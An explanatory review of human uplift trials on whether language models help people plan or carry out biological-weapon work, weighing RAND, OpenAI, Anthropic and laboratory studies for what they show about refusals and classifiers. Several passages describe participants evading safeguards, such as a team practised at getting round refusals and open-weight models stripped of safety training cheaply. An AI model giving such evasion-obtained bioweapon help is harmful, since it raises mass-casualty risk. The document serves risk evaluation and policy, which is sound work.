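# Studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and what they show about the value of model safeguards

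## What an uplift study measures and when it bears on safeguards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer detailed questions about biology, and some of those answers could help a person make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models train them to refuse dangerous questions and add other safeguards. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure how much help the models could give. In the standard trial, one group gets a language model and the internet, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. The uplift is how much better the first group does.

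Two trials from January 2024 started a dispute about the purpose of model safeguards. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the research institute RAND found no statistically significant uplift. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. Some readers concluded that if a model adds nothing to a search engine, its refusals protect nothing. In a neighbouring debate about models that anyone can download, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cited both trials in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and added that access to information may not be the main obstacle to an attack. The obvious reply to the argument against refusals is that a model that refuses to help will look unhelpful in a trial, as its makers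 intended.

### Safeguards and the model underneath

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has catalogued the main kinds. Refusal training makes a model decline dangerous requests but doesn't remove the information needed to answer them, so further training can undo it. A classifier is a separate program that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous, though it sometimes blocks a legitimate scientist. Developers can also watch for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, ban accounts, or check who a user is before granting access.

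Companies use several of these safeguards together. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses six at once, including cash rewards for outsiders who report ways to bypass the others.

Researchers use a refusal-free version of a model, a research copy that answers dangerous questions directly, to learn what the model could do without its safeguards. But some developers also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A refusal-free copy of such a model still lacks that knowledge, so a trial with that copy can show the value of refusals and classifiers but not of the filtering.

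Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can no longer enforce safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests and share the altered copy, although this takes considerable computing power and skill with the largest models.

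### Four chances of success

The dispute gets easier to follow once four quantities have names. Each is the chance that a given attacker succeeds:

- p0, with the internet only;
- pS, with the model as deployed, safeguards on;
- pU, with the same model and no safeguards;
- pA, with the best alternative source of help, whatever that is: another company's model, an open-weight model, a knowledgeable accomplice or, failing those, the internet. (So pA is never lower than p0.)

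An attacker who picks the best tool available has a chance of max(pU, pA) if the model has no safeguards, and max(pS, pA) if it has them. The safeguard therefore takes away

max(pU, pA) − max(pS, pA).

The following table uses invented numbers. In every row, p0 is 1%, the unsafeguarded model would raise the attacker's chance to 3%, and the safeguards hold it to 1.5%. Only the alternative changes.

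| Best alternative (pA) | Attacker's chance without the safeguard | Attacker's chance with it | What the safeguard removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2.5% | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | nothing |

The safeguard is equally good in every row, but it loses its value when the attacker switches from the model that refuses to another source of the same help. Kapoor and colleagues capture the general point with the term "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond some reference point such as web search or the closed models already on the market. The same model's marginal risk therefore changes with the reference point.

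The formula is crude. It supposes a single attacker who knows which tool is best and uses only that one, when real people combine sources. It also treats the safeguard as a fixed deduction, whereas much of what a safeguard does is waste the attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues build their model around that cost. In their version the chance of success is a curve that rises with the time an attacker spends. Someone who needs r answers, and can put Q requests per day to an unsafeguarded model, takes r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds a further stretch of time, E(r), and so

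pS(r/Q + E(r)) = pU(r/Q).

To use invented numbers again, if 60 days with the unsafeguarded model raise an attacker's chance of success to 3%, and evading the safeguard takes another 90 days, the same attacker reaches 3% on day 150. The safeguard's effect then depends on how many attackers would have given up by that day, which Clymer and colleagues ask threat experts to estimate. They multiply the resulting average chance of success by the expected number of attempts and the expected damage of a successful one.

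They define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, or pS − p0 in the notation used here. This is the added risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The value of the safeguards is the risk with the unsafeguarded assistant minus the risk with the safeguarded one, pU − pS, at least while the alternatives are poor. A company's safeguards can therefore be very valuable even when the remaining added risk is tiny.

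### One result, two explanations

Suppose a trial of a deployed model finds that pS and p0 are both 1%. The trial would give this result if the model provided no useful help even without its safeguard, so that pU was also 1%, or if pU was 3% and the safeguard blocked all of the uplift. If no better alternative to the model is available, the safeguard lowers the chance of success by two percentage points in the second case and has no effect in the first. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring pU, and a larger trial of the deployed model would only measure pS more precisely.

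A positive result doesn't show how well safeguards work either. If people do better with a deployed model, its safeguards may have failed, or they may have blocked the most dangerous help and let through the rest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) asked participants about this, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. For those models and tasks, the success rate with safeguards (pS) was probably not far below the rate without them (pU).

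An uplift study is evidence about safeguards only if we know whether they were on. This can be hard to establish. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies, and one described seeing "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an unannounced update. If such an update happens during a three-month trial, the results combine two versions of the product.

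Models "as deployed" also differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle high-risk biology prompts, tested whether 52 models refused as they should. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 5.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 96.4% of the time. Models from the same company also varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 28.1%.

Such percentages do not measure the value of a safeguard. A refusal rate does not even show which component refused, as Mahato (2026) points out in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*. Of six combinations of a hosted model and an added filter, two met the test for stopping risky questions more often than harmless ones. Both passed because of refusals on the model provider's side, and the added filters contributed −4.3 and 0.0 percentage points. A refusal matters only if the answer would have helped and the attacker cannot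 get it elsewhere, so Mahato rightly claims no reduction in biological risk from these results.

A better design tests one model before and after its maker adds safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this kind of test at Amazon, using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. The pre-release model gave what the paper calls material uplift for radiological plans only. Amazon then added training against the problem and updated its content filter, and when retested the model no longer crossed the threshold. The pre-release model had not crossed the threshold for biology, so by this measure there was no material gain for the new safeguards to remove. But the threshold is strict and would have excluded smaller gains. A gain had to be statistically significant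 and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised old ones.

### What kind of help, and to whom

No trial measures p0 or pU directly, because participants don't carry out an attack. Researchers measure a proxy instead, and the proxies differ a lot between trials.

Some trials score plans. Mouton and colleagues had experts grade written attack plans and left out the laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 participants. In both studies, the grades are experts' forecasts of whether a plan would work. Other trials score answers to questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate on sets of biology problems as people with the internet alone. The confidence interval, the range of true effects that the data leave plausible, was 2.63 to 6.87. OpenAI's trial also tested access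 to information, and Walsh (2024) remarked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it did not evaluate whether people could create a threat.

The remaining trials test people in a laboratory to account for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. A person with a correct protocol can still ruin the experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, uses the term "real uplift risk" only for gains in what people can do there, not gains in knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices on tasks that model part of a virologist's workflow. They concluded that there is a gap between results on computer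 benchmarks and usefulness in the physical laboratory.

The effect of AI help also depends on who receives it. Novices in these studies have little or no laboratory experience in biology, but the exact definition varies. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in the life sciences and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in them. Clymer and colleagues add a budget of under $30,000 to their definition. Experts start from a higher p0 and already have the tacit knowledge. Supplying one missing answer may greatly help someone who can keep cells alive without helping someone who cannot, so results from novices may be a poor guide to the effect on experts. Actual attackers do not volunteer for trials, so students or professionals stand in for them.

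### The argument in three premises

The claim "no uplift, so refusals protect nothing" can now be spelled out. It needs three premises:

1. The unsafeguarded model would add little, so that pU is close to p0.
2. The tasks in the trial stand for a real attack.
3. The finding will hold for later models.

Researchers can test whether the unsafeguarded model adds little by running the trial with a version that does not refuse requests. A trial of a deployed model cannot settle this, for the reason given above. Even with the refusal-free version, a null result does not by itself show that the model adds little. It means only that researchers could not distinguish the difference between the groups from chance, because either the difference or the study was too small. If the confidence interval runs from no help to a tripling of the success rate (again, invented figures), the model could add little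 or a lot.

How well a study's tasks represent a real attack depends partly on which routes to a weapon they cover. Researchers have to pick one route, and an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Laboratory trials test whether written tasks leave out the main difficulty. If bench work is the real obstacle, a large gain on written questions may barely change the chance of a successful attack. That would support scepticism about the value of refusals, but it would also mean that a null result on written plans is not strong evidence about weapons in either direction.

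The premise about later models seems the weakest of the three. An uplift study estimates the effect of one model on one group of people at one time, but a company deciding whether to keep its refusals is deciding about the model it will release next. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that people get better at using the models, and that researchers can't rerun a human trial on each new release as they can a benchmark. The control group's tools change too. Google now puts AI summaries above its search results, and Zhang and colleagues had to steer their internet-only participants away from them. Mouton and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2023 and wrote that they had not measured how far those models fell short of what attack planning requires.

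## The null results of early 2024 and what they could show

Mouton and colleagues tested whether a chatbot improves a plan for a biological attack. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, aiming to put a strategist, a biologist and an experienced user of language models in each. The teams played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a detailed plan.

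Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then rated each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product). This penalises lopsided plans. Ratings of 3 and 3 give 3.0, but 5 and 1 give 2.2.

Plans written with the internet alone averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for plans written with a model. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 64 of every 100 such experiments. No team in either group wrote a plan that the experts rated satisfactory.

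### The team that scored highest

RAND ran three extra teams, all with a model and in the same scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. RAND added the last team after noticing that others were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were practised at getting round safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the best result of the exercise. The internet-only team in that scenario scored 3.57.

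RAND went through the chat logs, talked to the team and found that its biology came mainly from diligent reading of published papers and that its central tactics did not come from the model. The team's score therefore does not show that the safeguards had been hiding how useful the models were. The score is probably a little inflated too. The team finished late, so only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, the team would still rank second.

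RAND had no similar team working without a model, so nobody can say how much the model added. Walsh concluded from this episode that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. The scores fit that conclusion, since the best and worst of the 15 teams worked on the same scenario with the same model, LLM B, and finished four points apart.

### What 12 teams could detect

When teams differ this much, a modest effect of the model is hard to see. RAND reported p-values, and the intervals and detection limit below come from a separate calculation using the 12 scores it published.

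The scores of the four internet-only teams have a variance of 0.34, and those of the eight teams with a model have a variance of 0.99. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46 points.

The observed difference of −0.22 is about half a standard error, which is consistent with RAND's test statistic of −0.49. With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors in each direction, from −1.2 to +0.8 for the two models together.

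| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| With LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| With LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| With either model (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario changes little: the combined interval becomes −1.4 to +1.0.

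The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 1.4 points, enough to raise the average plan from 3.5 to 4.9. On RAND's scale, a plan scored 3 has significant flaws and needs substantial revision, while a 5 has several modest flaws. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, so the study would have missed a true gain of that size about half the time. They acknowledged that the small sample may explain the lack of statistical significance.

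These two models, as the teams were able to use them, probably did not raise the average plan's score by much more than a point, and they certainly did not turn poor plans into workable ones, but the study could not have detected an improvement of half a point.

### Refusals in RAND's trial

Both models had their safeguards on. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web, and one reported that it had "defaulted to using Google instead". RAND thought this likely explained the similar scores. The comparison was therefore largely between groups that both relied on the internet.

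Teams using LLM A complained about its refusals, mostly those on biology. They scored 0.50 points lower than the internet-only teams on biological feasibility and 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility. One would expect this pattern if the refusals hurt most on biology, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.68 and p = 0.14), and RAND warned that the operational gain might be random.

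LLM B is better evidence for the sceptics. It answered more readily, and one team said it could easily get round the safeguards. Yet its teams did no better, and the interval extends only to a gain of about half a point. One LLM B team told RAND that it had got the information it needed, then received the lowest score of the 12. The safeguards did cause some difficulty, as another team sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. The model also gave useful information in small pieces, which users had to check against other sources. A version without safeguards would have removed the need for repeated attempts, but not the need for checking.

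RAND therefore compared proxies for pS and p0, but the value of refusals depends on pU, the chance without safeguards. RAND's main finding was that attack planning was beyond the capability of 2023 models. This is a claim about pU, so the trial supports it only to the extent that LLM B resembled a model without safeguards. Mouton and colleagues stated that they had not examined retrained models or models without guardrails, and that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

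### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI did use a model that did not refuse requests, but only for some of its participants. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks covering the steps from choosing an agent to releasing it. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which had also supplied 18 of RAND's 45 role-players, wrote the tasks. The graders did not know who had used the model.

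On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI suspected that completeness rose partly because language models' output includes details that people often find but leave out of their answers. GPT-4 did not save the participants time.

The experts had the refusal-free version and the students had the ordinary one. It looks as though one could subtract 0.25 from 0.88 and call the remaining 0.63 points the effect of refusals. But the people differed as well as the model, and OpenAI filled only two of the four cells that such a comparison needs:

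| | Ordinary GPT-4 | Refusal-free GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | not tested | +0.88 |
| Students | +0.25 | not tested |

Write G for the gain in accuracy. The gap is then the sum of two differences:

0.88 − 0.25 = [G(experts, refusal-free) − G(experts, ordinary)] + [G(experts, ordinary) − G(students, ordinary)].

The first bracket is the effect of refusals on experts and the second is the effect of expertise. The trial measured only their sum, 0.63 points. If experts get more out of any model because they ask better questions, the second bracket is positive and refusals explain less than 0.63 points. OpenAI did notice that the experts asked more detailed questions. But if experts gain less because they already know more, the second bracket is negative and refusals explain more than that.

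The refusal-free version also wrote longer lists and cited sources more readily, so it differed from standard GPT-4 in more than its lack of refusals. About half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. OpenAI declined to compare the two groups because its students were older and better educated than it had intended.

Refusals clearly affected the students' work. An automated text search found them in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert conversations, though these counts include a few technical errors. OpenAI also observed that people with the ordinary model spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards, but nobody knows how much this lowered their scores.

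OpenAI suggested that the refusal-free model may help explain why its results leaned towards uplift and RAND's did not. On that reading, RAND's null result is evidence that safeguards worked, the opposite of what the sceptics concluded from it. But like the comparison between experts and students, this one is confounded by other differences. RAND's teams had weeks and wrote whole plans, while OpenAI's participants worked alone and had hours.

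### The correction that decided significance

OpenAI reported that none of its differences was statistically significant, but this depended on its choice of method. A researcher who runs many tests will eventually get a "significant" result by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so with ten tests the threshold for each is 0.005. OpenAI ran separate tests for each measure, task and group, and no difference was significant after the correction. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct, the difference would have been significant.

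Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test. He said the correction for multiple comparisons suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, whereas this study's main question was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He seems right, and OpenAI itself noted that in this field a missed effect may be far worse than a false alarm, which supports his view.

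Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He counted how many experts scored at least 8 out of 10 on each of the five tasks. The GPT-4 group did better on every task, which he compared to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. He also pointed out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score on the formulation task, against one of 25 without it. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. Marcus rightly asked for a repeat with more experts and one test fixed in advance.

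Based on the footnote, refusal-free GPT-4 more likely than not helped experts find and write up information. It is harder to say how much that matters. Walsh noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who got nearly everything right could score the same as someone who got nothing right. The GPT-4 versions in the trial also had no web browsing or data analysis tools, which may have limited the gains.

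### Anthropic's three groups

A few weeks later, in March 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reported a trial that directly compared a model with and without safeguards. One group had only internet search, another had Claude 3 with its safeguards, and a third had a version without them. The group using the version without safeguards showed what the company believed was a minor gain in accuracy, and some time saved. The group with safeguards showed no change on either measure. This is what one would expect if the model helped a little and its safeguards removed that help.

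The evidence is thin. The card's account of the trial gives no group sizes and no figures for the gains. In a table of earlier trials, Gupta and colleagues list it as having 30 experts and finding no significant uplift. If Anthropic split them evenly, each group had ten people. A trial with groups that small can miss a sizeable change, and the difference between a minor gain and no gain may be chance. Anthropic had set its warning level at a 25% increase in accuracy over Google for people below expert level, and Claude 3 did not reach it.

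Still, Anthropic's design is the right one for testing whether refusals offer any protection, and its result suggests that they do, though the protection in this case was small.

### From the trials to policy

Much of the coverage dropped the qualifications. RAND's press release said, as Walsh quotes it, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this was an overstatement because the trial had tested only planning. The education company DeepLearning.AI gave its summary of OpenAI's study the title *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* and called the additional risk negligible. OpenAI, however, had written that access to its research-only GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to get information about biological threats.

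The results then became part of the US debate about whether to restrict open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on such models. The report's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, *Public Safety*, cites RAND's study repeatedly and states flatly that no current model, closed or open, offers uplift over sources on the internet. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions later.

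Waiting for better evidence was defensible, but the evidence did not support NTIA's flat statement. RAND had tested two models with guardrails and said so. The NTIA chapter itself notes that users can strip the safety training from an open-weight model, in one case for less than $200. A trial in which LLM A's refusals sent people back to Google is therefore weak evidence of what such a model would do once stripped. The two trials that included models without refusals leaned towards a small uplift. NTIA read the evidence better elsewhere in the chapter, where it cited RAND and called it unclear how the weapons-related information from open models compares with what people can get from closed models or search engines.

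OpenAI's study offers stronger support than a null result for the argument that refusals are useless, though NTIA did not make that argument. Its researchers were surprised at how easily people found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice for dangerous agents online. They concluded that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the bottleneck. If so, the internet already supplied much of what GPT-4's refusals withheld, and p0 was not far below pU. This reasoning applies to written information and leaves open whether a model could supply some of the missing expertise to someone working at the bench.

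None of these results was guaranteed to last. Mouton and colleagues wrote that the task might lie "just beyond" the models' reach or might always remain outside it. The news site DailyAI called it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, but also quoted Mouton repeating the warning about future models. By the end of 2025, RAND had published a paper with the opposite message, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

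## What models add without safeguards: the claims of 2025 and the laboratory trials

Between RAND's two papers, language models became much better at answering questions about biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) showed that models were rapidly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in the field. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had warned in January that such progress made large-scale risks from near-future models "increasingly hard to rule out".

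RAND researchers later studied agents, which are models that operate software by themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on specialised biology software and found that they could manage the first interactions with it. This ability could lower the expertise an attacker needs. The researchers included Ella Guest, who co-wrote the RAND study that reported a null result.

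These tests measure the model alone. Low scores are good evidence that a model can't help much, but high scores are weaker evidence that it can, because a novice still has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then do the work. By 2025 models scored too high for the tests to be reassuring, but the scores didn't establish that the models were dangerous.

### A precaution at Anthropic

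In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, including classifiers for weapons-related content. The company calls this level of protection ASL-3 and intends it for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

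Part of the evidence was a small trial, which Anthropic described in the model's system card, the technical report released with it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
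|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis found that the risk was acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more brought significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, which was reasonable with groups this small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval is roughly 1.7 to 3.8 for Opus 4 and roughly 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the extra protections.

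The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant in the planning trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

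*Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The company adopted them because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, which can be true of a harmless model that nobody has tested well enough. That uncertainty can still justify a precaution when a mistake could kill very many people. But critics of refusals can fairly reply that the decision does not show that pU, the chance of success with an unsafeguarded model, is high.

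The uncertainty remained in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still used the planning result from Opus 4 for the company's most capable model. Anthropic had not repeated the trial on Opus 4.6 because it now reserves such trials for weaker models that might not need the stricter protections. This saves money where the company would apply the protections anyway, but it leaves unknown how much the strongest models add. Few other companies could provide the missing evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, among seven developers, with a human trial.

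In June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls "High". A model at that level could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI placed o3 below this level, despite its virology score, and admitted that its assessments depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

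OpenAI's later wording has varied. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three models in the family as High in biology and chemistry, which leaves open whether they are. In the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, on a model for the life sciences, it stated as a finding that the evaluations had met the threshold, which is OpenAI's own.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

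The planning trials did not show whether people with a model would do better in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, tested this from June to August 2025 with 153 novices who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so not all were new to biology.

All participants took a four-hour course in using language models. They were then randomly assigned to two groups: 77 people had the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet with all such tools blocked. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group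 had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to models completed all three, compared with five people without access.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
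| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| A typical task, from a pooled model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

(The interval for cell culture comes from a separate calculation using the published percentages.)

The null result in the first row provides very little information. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because almost everyone failed, a trial of this size had little power to detect an effect. The team calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%. The result is compatible with models lowering a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

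The tasks that many people completed are more informative. Participants with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than those without. They also succeeded more often, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). The cell culture result is suggestive at best, because the team used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, and did not correct for testing several tasks.

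Participants with models also got further. At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of participants with models than without them completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. But an analysis of the furthest step each person reached also favored the models, and estimated the probability that they helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

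After seeing the low completion rates, the team chose a statistical model that combines all the tasks. The pooled estimate gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help with a typical task of this kind, and suggests that an effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The trial as a whole is best read as evidence of modest help. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial, and METR reported that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

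### Which safeguards were off

Hong and colleagues state that the models ran without safety classifiers, but turning off classifiers does not remove refusal training. Unless the companies also supplied versions without refusal training, the participants used ordinary commercial models minus one layer of protection. In that case, the trial measured something between pS, the chance with safeguards on, and pU, the chance with them off.

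For these tasks the difference was probably small, because the techniques were routine and the materials harmless, so there was little for the models to refuse. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether models can teach laboratory work, but it shows little about how refusals would affect an attacker, who would have to ask about something dangerous. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

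### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

People soon offered two competing explanations for the weak result. One was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that no chatbot can pass on in text, and the other was that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Which one is right matters for safeguards, because better models can overcome the limits of the mid-2025 models but perhaps not the need for tacit knowledge.

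*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It focuses on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose their materials and a method before doing any work by hand. Those choices are a problem suited to a computer, so one would expect a language model to help.

The original coding suggested that nearly everyone had solved the problem, since 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that a good number then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what they used in their final attempt.

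| People with models, cloning task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

By the original count, 44 people had a sound plan but failed in the laboratory. The notebooks show that 27 of them made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, however skilful they were. That leaves 17 failures for which poor technique is the natural explanation.

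The bad plans were partly due to the models' advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers in this task, so people with models submitted their requests sooner but were no more likely to get them right. Rodriguez and colleagues found several consequential mistakes in the advice. Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, and they also handle badly written prompts better. If all 60 people had started with a workable choice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

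That figure is an optimistic upper limit. The 29 people who chose well may also have been more skilled at lab work, and some of the others would have failed in the lab even with the right choice, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Coding people by their last attempt could also mislabel a few of them. Someone who chose correctly at first, spoiled the experiment and then switched to a wrong choice would count as having failed through bad planning. The count also covers only the group with models, so it doesn't measure how far better advice would have put them ahead of people using the internet alone.

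Most importantly, the reanalysis does not show that novices succeed more often with the newer models. A model that answers the researchers' question correctly removes one known cause of failure, but only another trial could show whether novices would then finish the task or get stuck at the next difficulty. The reanalysis does make it unsafe to cite the 2025 result as proof that the need for laboratory skill will protect against later models.

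### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about what the term covers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use it both for handling a pipette and for the judgement of an experienced virologist. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills, so inexperience is less of a barrier than many people assume.

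They argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly competition in engineering organisms. But most of those people had teachers. The control group in Active Site's trial is a better test because its members had neither a teacher nor a chatbot. Even so, 55% of them succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

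Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier laboratory pilot, run in 2024 with eight people. Claude gave no visible uplift because everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. However, the procedures were basic.

The third laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested OpenAI's o1 with ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five people with the model completed a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, the group using it would still have a lead at least that large about one time in four. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck.

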